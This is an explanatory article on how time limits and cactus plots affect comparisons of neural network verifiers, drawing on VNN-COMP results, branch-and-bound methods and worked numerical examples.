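# Time Limits and Cactus Plots in Comparisons of Neural Network Verifiers

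## What a verifier run produces and why it needs a time limit

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range. It aims to produce either a proof that covers the whole range or a specific input on which the network violates the requirement. Ordinary testing tries inputs one at a time, so it can miss inputs that cause failures. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers, networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and models that predict power flows in an electricity grid.

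A verifier may finish one check in under a second but run for days on another, even when the two networks look much the same. Anyone who compares verifiers therefore has to set a time limit, after which they stop a tool's work on a problem, and the choice of limit can determine which tool ranks first.

### One network, one property

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits. It receives a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which amounts to 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and computes ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is its answer. Pick an image of a 7 that the network classifies correctly, and pick a bound ε, say 0.1. The property to check is that the answer stays 7 however the pixels change, so long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Researchers call this local robustness, and Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International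 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write it as

arg maxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε,

where N is the network, x the original image and t the correct class. The norm on the right is the largest change to any single pixel.

The margin is the score for 7 minus the highest of the other nine scores. The property holds exactly when the margin is positive for every image in the permitted box, so a verifier has to determine whether the smallest margin in the box is positive.

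An instance consists of one network and one property, so changing the image or ε gives a new instance. Studies often run hundreds or thousands of instances on one network to estimate the share of images on which it is robust. Properties can also concern inputs other than images. For example, ACAS Xu, a widely used set of 45 small networks, issues turn advisories to aircraft. One of its properties requires that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network ranks neither "strong left" nor "strong right" as the worst option.

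Researchers founded the field's yearly competition, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in 2020 because users could no longer tell which of the many new tools to choose. The organisers now run all the entered tools themselves, on rented machines of roughly equal cost. Participants and outsiders propose the benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance in it.

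### How a run can end

A verifier run has six possible outcomes, and only two of them determine whether the property holds. The points in the table come from the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | What happened | What follows about the property | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | The tool found a proof | It holds | 10 |
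| Falsified | The tool found a counterexample | It fails | 10 |
| Unknown | The tool stopped by itself without deciding | Nothing | 0 |
| Timeout | The run reached the time limit without an answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Error | The tool crashed, or could not read the network | Nothing | 0 |
| Wrong answer | The tool claimed a proof where a counterexample exists, or a counterexample that is not one | Nothing, though the user believes otherwise | −150 |

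Much of the literature uses "UNSAT" for proved and "SAT" for falsified, because the tools look for an input that satisfies the description of a counterexample. A tool's solved count is the number of instances it correctly proves or falsifies within the time limit.

Anyone can easily check a falsified instance by running the network on the alleged counterexample, as the VNN-COMP organisers do. A claim of proof usually comes with nothing comparable to check, so an error can go unnoticed for a long time. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) found such an error using instances in which a counterexample had to exist, because the permitted change to the input exceeded the exact distance at which the network's answer flips. A popular verifier reported some of these instances as proved because of a bug, since corrected, in how it handled conditions joined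 by "or".

In 2026, eight of the thirteen entrants had at least one result that Ladner and colleagues list as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. The winner had one such result, and a newcomer called Agate had 955. Agate's developer describes a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Without checks for such results, a tool could raise its solved count by guessing.

Unknown and timeout results both score nothing, but a longer limit can help only a tool that ran out of time, not one that gave up. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which gave a group of verifiers 900 seconds per instance, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the limit and were therefore timeouts. Almost a third came in the first few seconds, from tools that in effect rejected the instance. Many papers merge the two categories. *Formal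 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, records a query as unknown once it exceeds its allotted time, typically 45 seconds of search. That is harmless for its purpose, but readers who want to know what a longer limit would have changed need the two reported separately.

### Attack first, then bounds, then splitting

Most modern verifiers apply their methods to an instance in roughly the same order, from the least computationally demanding to the most. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) describes this pattern for three leading verifiers.

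A tool of this kind looks for a counterexample early on. It starts from the original image, or from a random point near it, and repeatedly nudges the pixels within the permitted box in the direction that shrinks the margin. If the margin drops below zero, the tool has falsified the instance, often within seconds. Brix and colleagues stress that a failed attack is inconclusive, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

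The tool also computes bounds. Many networks consist of neurons called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Neurons whose input is always positive or always negative over the permitted box behave like linear functions. The rest are called unstable, because their input may have either sign. A bounding method replaces each unstable neuron with a simpler approximation that is guaranteed to enclose its true behaviour, then works through the layers to obtain a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves the property, but a bound of zero or less is inconclusive because the approximation may be too loose.

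At that point a tool can stop without an answer or split the problem into subproblems, as branch and bound does. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) outlines the procedure. The tool keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a subproblem off the list, looks for a counterexample and computes a bound. If the bound is not positive, it splits the subproblem in two, usually by assuming that the input of one unstable neuron is positive in one half and negative in the other, and puts both halves back on the list. When the list is empty, the property is proved.

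A toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), shows how splitting works. Let the margin be 1.5 − a − b. Since a + b equals the absolute value of x, the smallest margin is 0.5 and the property holds. A crude bounding method that treats each neuron separately finds that a and b can each reach 1, so it can guarantee only that the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which neither proves nor disproves the property. Splitting on the sign of x gives a tighter bound. When x is positive or zero, b is exactly 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. The same bound holds when x is negative or zero, because a is then 0. These two cases cover every input, so the property is proved.

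A sharper method needs no split. It bounds each neuron from above by a straight line, a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2, so a + b ≤ 1 and the margin is at least 0.5. On real networks the sharper bound takes longer to compute, so verifier designers have to choose between many quick steps and fewer slow ones.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier would decide every instance it supports if it had unlimited time and memory, but an incomplete verifier may return unknown however long it runs. Branch and bound over ReLU neurons is complete because a network has finitely many unstable neurons, and fixing the sign of each one leaves a linear problem that the tool can solve exactly.

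SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, is an incomplete tool. It runs an attack, tries two bounding methods in turn and then stops. It still solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track, so many instances evidently do not need the computationally heavy search that a complete verifier performs.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, which no one can give it in practice. A network with n unstable neurons can require up to 2ⁿ subproblems. Better algorithms avoid most of them on most instances, but probably not on all, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Kaulen and colleagues note, citing Katz and others. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

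So every practical implementation can stop without an answer. The main loop in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) runs until no subproblems are left or time runs out, and it returns "Unknown" if time runs out. De Palma and colleagues conclude that timeouts make complete verifiers incomplete in practice. *E-Globe* (2026), on the other hand, presents a formally incomplete verifier that, according to its developers, handles nearly all instances. The label "complete" is therefore a poor guide to how many instances a tool will solve within a fixed time limit.

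### From seconds to days

How long a run takes depends little on the size of the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares networks that classify handwritten digits, all at ε = 0.1. One with 4,804 ReLUs took 3.52 seconds per image on average. Another with the same architecture but different training took about a hundred times as long, while a third, ten times larger, took 46.33 seconds. The time tracked the number of unstable neurons better than the total number. The first network had about 121 unstable neurons on average, which in principle allows more than 10³⁶ combinations of signs, so the solver must have ruled out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

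The ACAS Xu networks all have 300 neurons and five inputs, yet the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. Tools have since become faster, and three entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Verifiers still time out on harder networks. For one new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on 60,000 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 2,994 of them, about 5%. The timeout rate differed between two image classifiers with the same wide architecture. It was 14.33% for the one trained for a small permitted change and 1.32% for the one trained for a change four times as large.

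Unsolved instances can take up almost all of an experiment's running time. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 600 seconds on 500 instances from a benchmark named Marabou. It solved 193 and used 51.73 hours of GPU time. If each of the other 307 runs lasted the full 600 seconds, they took about 51.2 of those hours, and the solved instances took about ten seconds each on average. On a small convolutional network, the same tool solved 979 of 980 instances in 1.26 hours. A user cannot tell beforehand whether an instance will be solved within the limit because, as Kaulen and colleagues note, it is not known what makes certain instances hard.

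### What a timeout leaves open

When a run reaches a limit of 600 seconds without an answer, the experimenter learns only that the tool's running time on this instance exceeds 600 seconds, which statisticians call a censored observation. The record is the same whether the tool would have finished at second 601 or after three weeks.

A timeout also doesn't show that a network is probably unsafe, or that it is probably safe because no counterexample turned up. De Palma and colleagues give a small example with a classifier for breast cancer data that takes nine measurements as input. They ask a verifier, one measurement at a time, whether the prediction could change if that measurement varied along with those already found harmless. The verifier times out on the seventh and the ninth. A standard method then counts both as measurements that matter to the prediction, although either may be harmless.

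The number of instances each tool solves therefore depends on the time limit. A higher limit turns some timeouts into answers, but how many varies by tool. Tools also differ in which instances they can solve. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested several verifiers on 79 networks and found that none was best throughout.

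Published comparisons mostly present their results as solved-count tables or cactus plots. A solved-count table gives one number per tool. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, for example, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, Vibecheck 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. A cactus plot has a curve for each tool, showing how the number of instances solved varies with the time limit per instance. Both can come from the same runs, yet a reader may prefer one tool after seeing the table and another after seeing the plot. When does that happen, and which should the reader believe?

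## Why the order of verifiers changes with the time limit

A solved-count table and a cactus plot from the same runs can make different tools look better, because the table shows results at one time limit and the plot also shows them at every shorter limit. Let N(t) be the number of instances that a tool correctly proves or falsifies within t seconds each. N(t) never falls as t grows, because an instance solved within 10 seconds is also solved within 20. Ranking tools by solved count at limit T compares only their values of N(T).

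### When one tool leads at every limit

Tool A dominates tool B if A's curve is never below B's and is above it at one or more limits. B is then never ahead, though the two may tie at some limits. If the curves differ and neither tool dominates, A leads at some limit and B at another, so whoever sets the limit can decide the winner.

Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, define dominance in this way for algorithms that make random choices. They ran each algorithm many times on a single instance and plotted the share of runs that had succeeded after a given number of steps. In one example, two algorithms tackle satisfiability, the problem of finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. The first levels off at a success rate of about 8%, the second keeps improving, and the curves cross at about 420 steps. Hoos and Stützle write that when two such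 curves intersect, the result of the comparison "depends entirely on the cutoff time". The same argument applies to verifiers, with counts of solved instances in place of success rates.

Dominance compares the total number of instances solved, so A can dominate B without being faster on every instance. For example, A might solve one instance in 1 second and another in 10, while B takes 20 seconds on the first and 2 on the second. B's count never exceeds A's, but B is the better choice for someone who cares only about the second instance. In *Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–1999*, Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner (2000) apply a stricter test to theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs of logical statements. They rank one prover above another if it solves every problem the other solves and at least one more.

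Reading N(100) off runs that had a limit of 600 seconds assumes that the tool would have done the same things in the first 100 seconds under a 100-second limit. But in VNN-COMP the script that starts a tool receives the time limit along with the network and the property, as Ladner and colleagues describe, so a tool can plan around it. Theorem provers may already do so. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) reran provers on theorems they had failed to prove, raising the limit from 3,600 to 15,000 seconds, and they found some proofs in well under 3,600 seconds. The provers may have scheduled their strategies differently because of the longer limit, although the new machine also let them use several processors at once.

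### A fast incomplete tool against a slow complete one

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 instances. An incomplete tool solves 60 of them within 2 seconds and never solves another. A complete tool solves nothing in its first 6 seconds, and from then on its solved count is

N(t) = 20 + 20 · log₁₀(t/6),

until it has solved all 100. To the nearest whole instance, the two tools compare as follows.

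| Time limit | Incomplete tool | Complete tool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 60 | 0 |
| 60 s | 60 | 40 |
| 100 s | 60 | 44 |
| 600 s | 60 | 60 |
| 1,200 s | 60 | 66 |
| 3,600 s | 60 | 76 |

A researcher who set a limit of 100 seconds would correctly report that the incomplete tool won by 16 instances, while one who set a limit of an hour would correctly report that the complete tool won by the same margin.

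Each doubling of the limit adds 20 · log₁₀ 2, or about 6, instances to the complete tool's count, but the extra running time grows steeply with the limit. If the runs go one after another, raising the limit from 6 to 12 seconds adds less than eight minutes to the tool's total running time, while raising it from 600 to 1,200 seconds adds about six hours.

The crossover depends heavily on the slope of the complete tool's curve. If the tool gains s instances for every tenfold increase in time, the two tools tie at 6 · 10^(40/s) seconds. That is 600 seconds for s = 20, about 240 for s = 25, and about 1,900 for s = 16. The height of the incomplete tool's curve matters as much. If that tool solved 66 instances instead of 60, the tie would come at about 1,200 seconds with s = 20. A difference of a few instances can therefore move the crossover from one side of a plausible time limit to the other.

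A longer start-up overhead has less effect on a late crossover than on the counts at a short time limit. Ten extra seconds of start-up would shift the complete tool's whole curve ten seconds to the right, moving the crossover only from 600 to 610 seconds. At a limit of 15 seconds, however, the same delay would reduce the complete tool's count from 28 to zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports differences of this size on the easiest ACAS Xu instances, where the verifier nnenum took about 1.5 seconds, α,β-CROWN about 8 and NeuralSAT about 18. The competition's organisers measure each tool's overhead and adjust its limits to compensate. If the complete tool instead ran at half speed throughout, all its times would double and the crossover would move to 1,200 seconds.

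The logarithm in the model comes from research on theorem provers. For each of ten provers, Sutcliffe and colleagues sorted the solved problems by running time. They found that the time for the x-th problem grew roughly exponentially, as they expected for a search space that grows exponentially. They fitted curves of the form t = a · e^(bx) to the best times of all provers combined. Solving for x gives x = ln(t/a)/b, so the number of solved problems rises with the logarithm of the time. The complete tool in the example follows this formula with a = 0.6 and b ≈ 0.115. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which describes a theorem prover built on a language model, also reports that the share of problems solved grows with the logarithm of the computation used.

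A verifier's solved count need not grow logarithmically with the time limit. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the tools' combined correct verdicts were spread much more evenly over the 900 seconds allowed. If a tool solved instances at a perfectly steady rate, doubling the limit would double its solved count, and it would overtake an incomplete rival far sooner than the logarithmic model predicts. The logarithmic model is a reasonable first guess, and anyone with the running times can check it for each tool.

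### Why two complete tools can change places

Crossovers also occur between tools that would both solve everything if given unlimited time. For branch and bound, a simple model of the running time on an instance is

time = start-up overhead + number of subproblems × cost per subproblem.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) supports the second part of this formula, observing that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of the total time spent on bounding.

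A designer can reduce either factor, usually by increasing the other. In an example that again uses invented numbers and ignores start-up for now, one tool computes loose bounds at 1 millisecond per subproblem. A second tool computes tight bounds at 100 milliseconds per subproblem but needs only the square root of the first tool's number of subproblems. This would happen if tight bounds settled every branch after half as many splits, since a full tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves and one of depth 10 has about a thousand. Real search trees are far less regular, but *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) likewise justifies tightening bounds after each split as a way to limit the tree's exponential growth.

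| Subproblems with loose bounds | Subproblems with tight bounds | Time with loose bounds | Time with tight bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 s | 10 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 s | 100 s |

The difficulty of an instance can be measured by the number of subproblems it needs with loose bounds. Within t seconds, the loose tool solves every instance of difficulty up to 1,000t, and the tight tool solves every instance of difficulty up to 100t². The two maximum difficulties are equal at t = 10. With a limit of 1 second, the loose tool can handle a difficulty of 1,000 and the tight tool only 100. With a limit of 60 seconds, the loose tool can handle 60,000 and the tight tool 360,000.

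The crossover at 10 seconds depends only on the tools, but the instances determine whether it shows up in the results. If no instance has a difficulty above 10,000, the tight tool never takes the lead. If none has a difficulty between 60,000 and 360,000, the tools tie at a limit of 60 seconds.

Start-up overhead matters more here than in the comparison with the incomplete tool. If the tight tool takes 5 seconds to start, the crossover moves from 10 seconds to nearly 19, because the loose tool keeps solving instances while the tight one catches up.

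In practice, the time verifiers take per subproblem can differ by more than the hundredfold in the example. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, measured the average time per subproblem on 20 ACAS Xu properties. An older verifier, Planet, took 1.5 milliseconds and their own BaBSB took 1.81 seconds, but BaBSB made up for this by needing far fewer subproblems.

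Bunel and colleagues' results also suggest a cause of crossovers that the formula leaves out. On a small convolutional network, another of their tools, BaBSR, was well ahead on easy properties, but MIPplanet, which hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, did slightly better on the hardest. They suspect that the rough estimates BaBSR uses to choose which neuron to split may become uninformative after many splits, so it needs more subproblems than its early progress would suggest. On a larger network, each bound took so long to compute that BaBSR could make less than a tenth as many splits within the hour as on the small one, and it stayed ahead throughout. That fits their explanation, although they did not test it separately.

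Some tools do much of their tightening before the first split. Mathematicians have studied this choice in integer programming, where a solver can add cuts, which are extra linear constraints that improve the bound but slow down every later subproblem. *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut* (2021) considers an idealised search in which cuts and splits keep the same strength throughout. In this model, a solver never needs to add cuts after the first node to get the smallest tree, but later cuts may shorten the running time. In *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, Han and Kazachkov (2026) also count the time spent generating cuts. They prove that when both halves of every split improve the bound equally, at least one of the fastest trees has all its cuts at the start.

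A verifier that works this way spends a fixed amount of time on every instance that reaches the cutting stage, then searches a smaller tree. Its solved count would tend to stay low at first and then rise quickly, so a short time limit could stop it just before it benefited from the early work.

### Curves that cross more than once

One crossover does not establish which tool leads at all longer limits. The example with 100 instances shows this if the incomplete tool is replaced with one that switches methods. The new tool solves 50 instances within 2 seconds using quick bounds, then runs an exact method that solves nothing more until 300 seconds. It solves 30 more at a steady rate between 300 and 400 seconds, and none after that. With these invented figures, it has three crossovers with the complete tool from before.

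| Time limit | Tool that switches method | Complete tool | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 50 | 40 | Switching tool |
| 250 s | 50 | 52 | Complete tool |
| 600 s | 80 | 60 | Switching tool |
| 7,200 s | 80 | 82 | Complete tool |

The lead changes at about 190, 315 and 6,000 seconds. Researchers who tried only limits of 60 and 600 seconds would find the switching tool ahead both times and might conclude that the limit makes no difference.

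Switching algorithms during a run is common because it makes sense for users. Hoos and Stützle recommend running the first of their two algorithms, with restarts, for about 500 steps and then switching to the second. The verifier NNV first tests a fixed number of sample inputs for counterexamples. If it finds none, it computes a coarse enclosure of the network's possible outputs, then a finer one, and finally an exact one where possible. Ladner and colleagues note that the starting point varies by benchmark, so the jumps in NNV's curve may come at different times on different benchmarks. Agate instead runs its attack and its branch and bound in parallel.

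A mixture of instances can have the same effect even if no tool changes its method. Suppose a set combines small networks, which most tools solve in seconds, with large ones that take minutes. Each tool's curve is then the sum of two curves. One tool may lead early on the small networks, and another may catch up on those but fall behind again on the large ones. When Hoos and Stützle averaged one algorithm's success curves over 100 formulas, restarting it after about 750 steps appeared to be best. The individual formulas had no best restart point, and the apparent optimum came only from mixing easy formulas with hard ones. A bend in a verifier's pooled curve may likewise come from the mix of instances and not from how the verifier works.

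Two curves that stay within one or two instances of each other can cross many times only because running times vary from run to run, so such crossings mean very little.

### When a curve is flat at the limit

A tool whose curve has levelled off by the time limit can still solve more instances if the limit is raised. The complete tool in the example needs about 12% more time for each further instance, which is less than a second at the beginning but more than seven minutes at a limit of an hour. It gains only one or two instances in the last ten minutes of that hour, but would gain six more if the limit doubled.

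Sutcliffe and colleagues call the point where a prover's solving times start to climb sharply its Peter Principle Point. They argue that beyond it, a linear increase in time solves few additional problems. *Resource Limit Independence*, a seminar page from TPTP, the project that maintains the provers' standard problem library, asserts that every system has such a point. In Sutcliffe and colleagues' data, the best provers of 1997 together solved 181 of 314 problems, with the slowest of these solutions taking 831 seconds. Their fitted curve predicts only 184 solved at 1,132 seconds.

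That is good advice about small extensions, but an exponential curve has no natural point at which it turns steep. In the example, the second half of any linear time axis contains six of the complete tool's solved instances, whether the axis ends at 60 seconds or at 6,000. The place where the curve appears to bend therefore depends on the time limit the experimenter chose, and six instances may be enough to change a ranking.

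A prover can find proofs well after a time limit that seemed final. In the reruns reported in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures*, the prover E found no proof for five of the twelve hard theorems in the first 3,600 seconds, so its curve for these five stayed at zero until then. It then proved three of them, after 5,166, 8,648 and 14,120 seconds. The researchers had picked the theorems because they seemed hard for provers, so the result does not indicate how often late proofs occur in an ordinary set.

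A flat curve sometimes stays flat for a long time. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2011) examined planners, programs that look for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and asked whether its 30-minute limit had been unfair to any of them. Very few of the runs that ended on their own had taken more than 15 minutes, so it concluded that any limit above that would have given much the same results. The data support this for limits between 15 and 30 minutes, but they cannot rule out a planner that would have succeeded after five hours.

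A complete verifier's curve can also have a long flat stretch. Kaulen and colleagues checked the progress of three branch-and-bound verifiers every ten seconds, up to a limit of 600 seconds, and report that few instances of the Marabou benchmark were solved after the first check. It would be hard to tell these complete tools from incomplete ones by their curves alone.

Counting unknowns and timeouts separately is useful here, because extra time doesn't help a tool that stopped early without an answer, unless the tool adapts its methods to the time limit.

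## Choosing the time limit

The ranking of two verifiers can change as the time limit increases, so whoever compares them needs a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on the tools. They can base it on roughly how long the people who will use the answers would wait for each one, and how many they need.

### Waiting time and number of answers

A manufacturer that checks one collision-avoidance network before installing it might need only a few hundred answers and could let a hard instance run overnight. A researcher who measures the robustness of an image classifier on 10,000 test images cannot wait that long for each one, because even at one minute each, the runs take almost a week on one machine.

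Some applications need many verifier runs to produce a single result. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components one by one, removing each only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a range of inputs. One network, which classifies small photographs, has 72 filters as its components, so finding one circuit takes 72 runs and finding the experiment's 100 circuits takes 7,200.

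With the paper's limit of 45 seconds, branch and bound takes at most 90 hours in those runs. A limit of 1,000 seconds would raise the maximum to 2,000 hours, or 83 days. A timeout also does little harm in this application, since the algorithm just keeps a component that it might have dropped. When the researchers checked circuits found by a method that needs less computation, only 1% to 5% of the checks timed out, depending on the dataset.

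Users can sometimes reduce the number of verifier runs instead of the time limit. The same paper describes a binary search that would need only six or seven runs for the 72 filters, though it guarantees only that at least one component of the resulting circuit is indispensable. Seven runs could each have a limit of nearly eight minutes and take no longer in total than 72 runs of 45 seconds.

Related runs can also share work. De Palma and colleagues modify branch and bound to return its subproblems with its result, so that a later run on a similar property can start from them. They report that this usually speeds up verification considerably but can slow it down when too many subproblems are saved. When runs depend on one another, a single time limit for the whole series makes more sense than a separate limit for each run, because time spent on one run may shorten the next.

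### Six hours per benchmark

In VNN-COMP, the time limits of all instances in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours. A proposer who gives all n instances the same limit can therefore set it to at most 21,600/n seconds, which is 360 seconds each for 60 instances and 20 seconds each for 1,080.

The table shows 2026 limits, based on the rules and benchmark statistics reported by Ladner and colleagues. Where a proposer states no limit, the figure is the benchmark's total time limit divided by its number of instances.

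| Benchmark | Instances | Sum of limits | Limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 6.0 h | 20 s (stated) |
| CORA | 180 | 1.5 h | about 30 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 5.6 h | 100 s (stated) |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 6.0 h | 116 s (stated) |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 6.0 h | about 360 s |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 45 | 6.0 h | 480 s (stated) |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 11.5 h | about 600 s |
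| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15.0 h | about 900 s |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 6.0 h | about 1,200 s |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 6.0 h | about 3,600 s |

LinearizeNN and ml4acopf exceed the six-hour cap, although the rules list no exception. Their time limits average 15 and 10 minutes per instance, so the proposers may have picked a round number without adding up the total.

The computed figures are averages, and limits can differ within a benchmark. Relusplitter, for example, takes instances from earlier competitions and rewrites their networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. Its proposers used earlier results to shorten the limits and gave the rewritten instances three times as long.

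Several of these limits are six hours divided by the number of instances, and have little to do with how long anyone would wait. ACAS Xu has 186 instances because researchers settled on that set years ago, so its limit is 21,600/186, or about 116 seconds. The proposers of Traffic Signs Recognition used three images for each combination of three networks and five sizes of permitted change. That makes 45 instances, so the limit is 480 seconds. For TLL Verify Bench, the proposer instead fixes the limit first, and a script then includes as many networks as fit into six hours.

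Under a fixed compute budget, a longer time limit means fewer instances and a less precise result. If a tool solves about half of a randomly drawn set, the standard error of that share is 1.5 percentage points with 1,080 instances, 6.5 with 60, and 20 with 6. Running six instances with a limit of an hour each can show whether a tool ever solves a very hard problem, but it can hardly rank two tools that perform similarly.

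About three quarters of the 3,373 instances in VNN-COMP's main track belong to benchmarks with an average time limit under two minutes, so a tool's total solved count mostly measures what it can do in that time. The official score gives more weight to longer limits, because it weights all benchmarks equally and 13 of the 24 have a longer average limit.

The limits matter more than they used to. Until 2024, tools could earn extra points for fast answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the organisers dropped this bonus in 2025, and they did not bring it back in 2026. With a limit of 100 seconds, a tool now earns the same points for an answer after 1 second as for one after 99, so speed affects the score only when it determines whether the tool answers within the limit.

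Start-up overhead also matters more when limits are short. In 2026 it ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for a tool called ACT. Without the organisers' adjustment, ACT would spend more than half of its 20 seconds starting up on every safeNLP instance. A comparison without such an adjustment should use limits that are more than a few times the longest overhead, unless users would also have to wait for the start-up.

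Many proposers also enter tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, one of them jointly with another group. Researchers at Stony Brook University, which entered nnenum and Vibecheck, proposed the three benchmarks with the longest average limits. This doesn't show that anyone chose a limit to suit a tool. For instance, the VGGNet16 network has 138 million parameters and would probably need long runs with any verifier. But a limit can change a ranking, so it would be better if someone without an entry set it, or if the organisers also published the ranking at other limits.

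### Limits in research papers

Researchers who run their own experiments have no six-hour cap, and early experiments allowed hours for each run. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019), which proposes a way to choose the next neuron to split, gave each ACAS Xu network three hours per property. Bunel and colleagues allowed two hours per property but cut this to one hour for two sets because they contained so many properties. These experiments also ran on different hardware.

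| Work | Limit per run | Hardware for a run |
|---|---|---|
| *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* | 3 hours | Desktop processor, no parallel computation |
| Bunel and colleagues | 2 hours, or 1 hour for two large sets | One core of a desktop processor |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 600 seconds | 28 processor cores and a data-centre GPU |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | 45 seconds of branch and bound | Two processor cores, mostly with a GPU |

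For ACAS Xu, the limit fell by a factor of about 90, from three hours in 2019 to 116 seconds in 2026. The drop doesn't measure how much faster verifiers became, because a single processor core does far less in a second than the competition's machines, most of which have a GPU. A limit in seconds is meaningful only together with the hardware, and a researcher who reuses an older paper's limit on a faster machine allows more computation.

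Papers also differ in what they time. The 45-second limit in the circuit-discovery paper covers only branch and bound, so a run can last longer. Bunel and colleagues also capped memory at 20 gigabytes, and a run that hits that cap can end without an answer well before the time limit. Readers need to know about these differences before they compare solved counts across papers.

Sometimes one tool is so far ahead that the exact limit hardly matters. In Bunel and colleagues' ACAS Xu experiment, the early verifier Reluplex solved 79.26% of the properties in two hours, while their own BaBSB solved 98.40% in one. BaBSB would therefore have been well ahead at any limit between one and two hours.

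### The case for short limits and the case for long ones

The CORA benchmark has a deliberately short time limit. According to its proposal, verifying a single instance can take several days, which is often hard to justify, particularly where safety is critical. The benchmark contains networks trained in three ways, two of which aim to make verification easier. A short limit rewards fast tools and shows how much this training helps. On this view, someone whose network takes days to verify should consider training it differently.

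Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed Challenging Certified Training, worries about the instances that such a limit would leave undecided. He started with image classifiers already trained to be easy to verify, but α,β-CROWN timed out on about 5% of the runs at 1,000 seconds. He argues that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. His benchmark therefore includes instances that were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds.

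Both sides want verification to take a reasonable amount of computing, but they disagree mainly about what a benchmark should encourage. The CORA argument is strongest for networks that developers retrain often, because every new version needs new proofs. It is weaker for a network certified once and used for years, where a few days of computing may be a small part of the total cost. Kaulen's argument matters most to those who need an answer on nearly every instance. He also has at least a partial reply to the suggestion to train networks differently, because his networks were trained that way and some instances remained hard.

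The competition's six-hour budget makes Kaulen's aim harder to achieve. It allows his 60 instances an average time limit of 360 seconds, just over a third of the 1,000-second limit he used to measure their difficulty. Keeping the 1,000-second limit would have required almost 17 hours for all 60 instances, or a reduction to 21 instances to fit within six hours.

### What timeouts cost

At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts in Kaulen's preliminary runs used about 832 hours of machine time, or nearly 35 days. The other 57,006 runs would have had to average more than 52 seconds each to use as much.

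Those 832 hours still left some images undecided. Two of the networks have the same task and permitted input change, and differ mainly in width. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and on which α,β-CROWN proved it robust. The wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%. If every image that timed out were robust, the figures would rise to 72.62% and 74.61%. The standard network therefore has the higher certified accuracy at 1,000 seconds, but either network could be robust on more images. A time limit can affect rankings of networks as well as rankings of tools.

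Raising the limit to 2,000 seconds would help only if it turned enough of the timeouts into answers. Suppose it did so for 150 of the 2,994, or about one in twenty. The other 2,844 would each run for another 1,000 seconds, a total of 790 hours, and the 150 successful runs would add at most 42 hours. Each new answer would take more than five machine-hours. That may be acceptable for a safety certificate, but probably not for a table that compares training methods.

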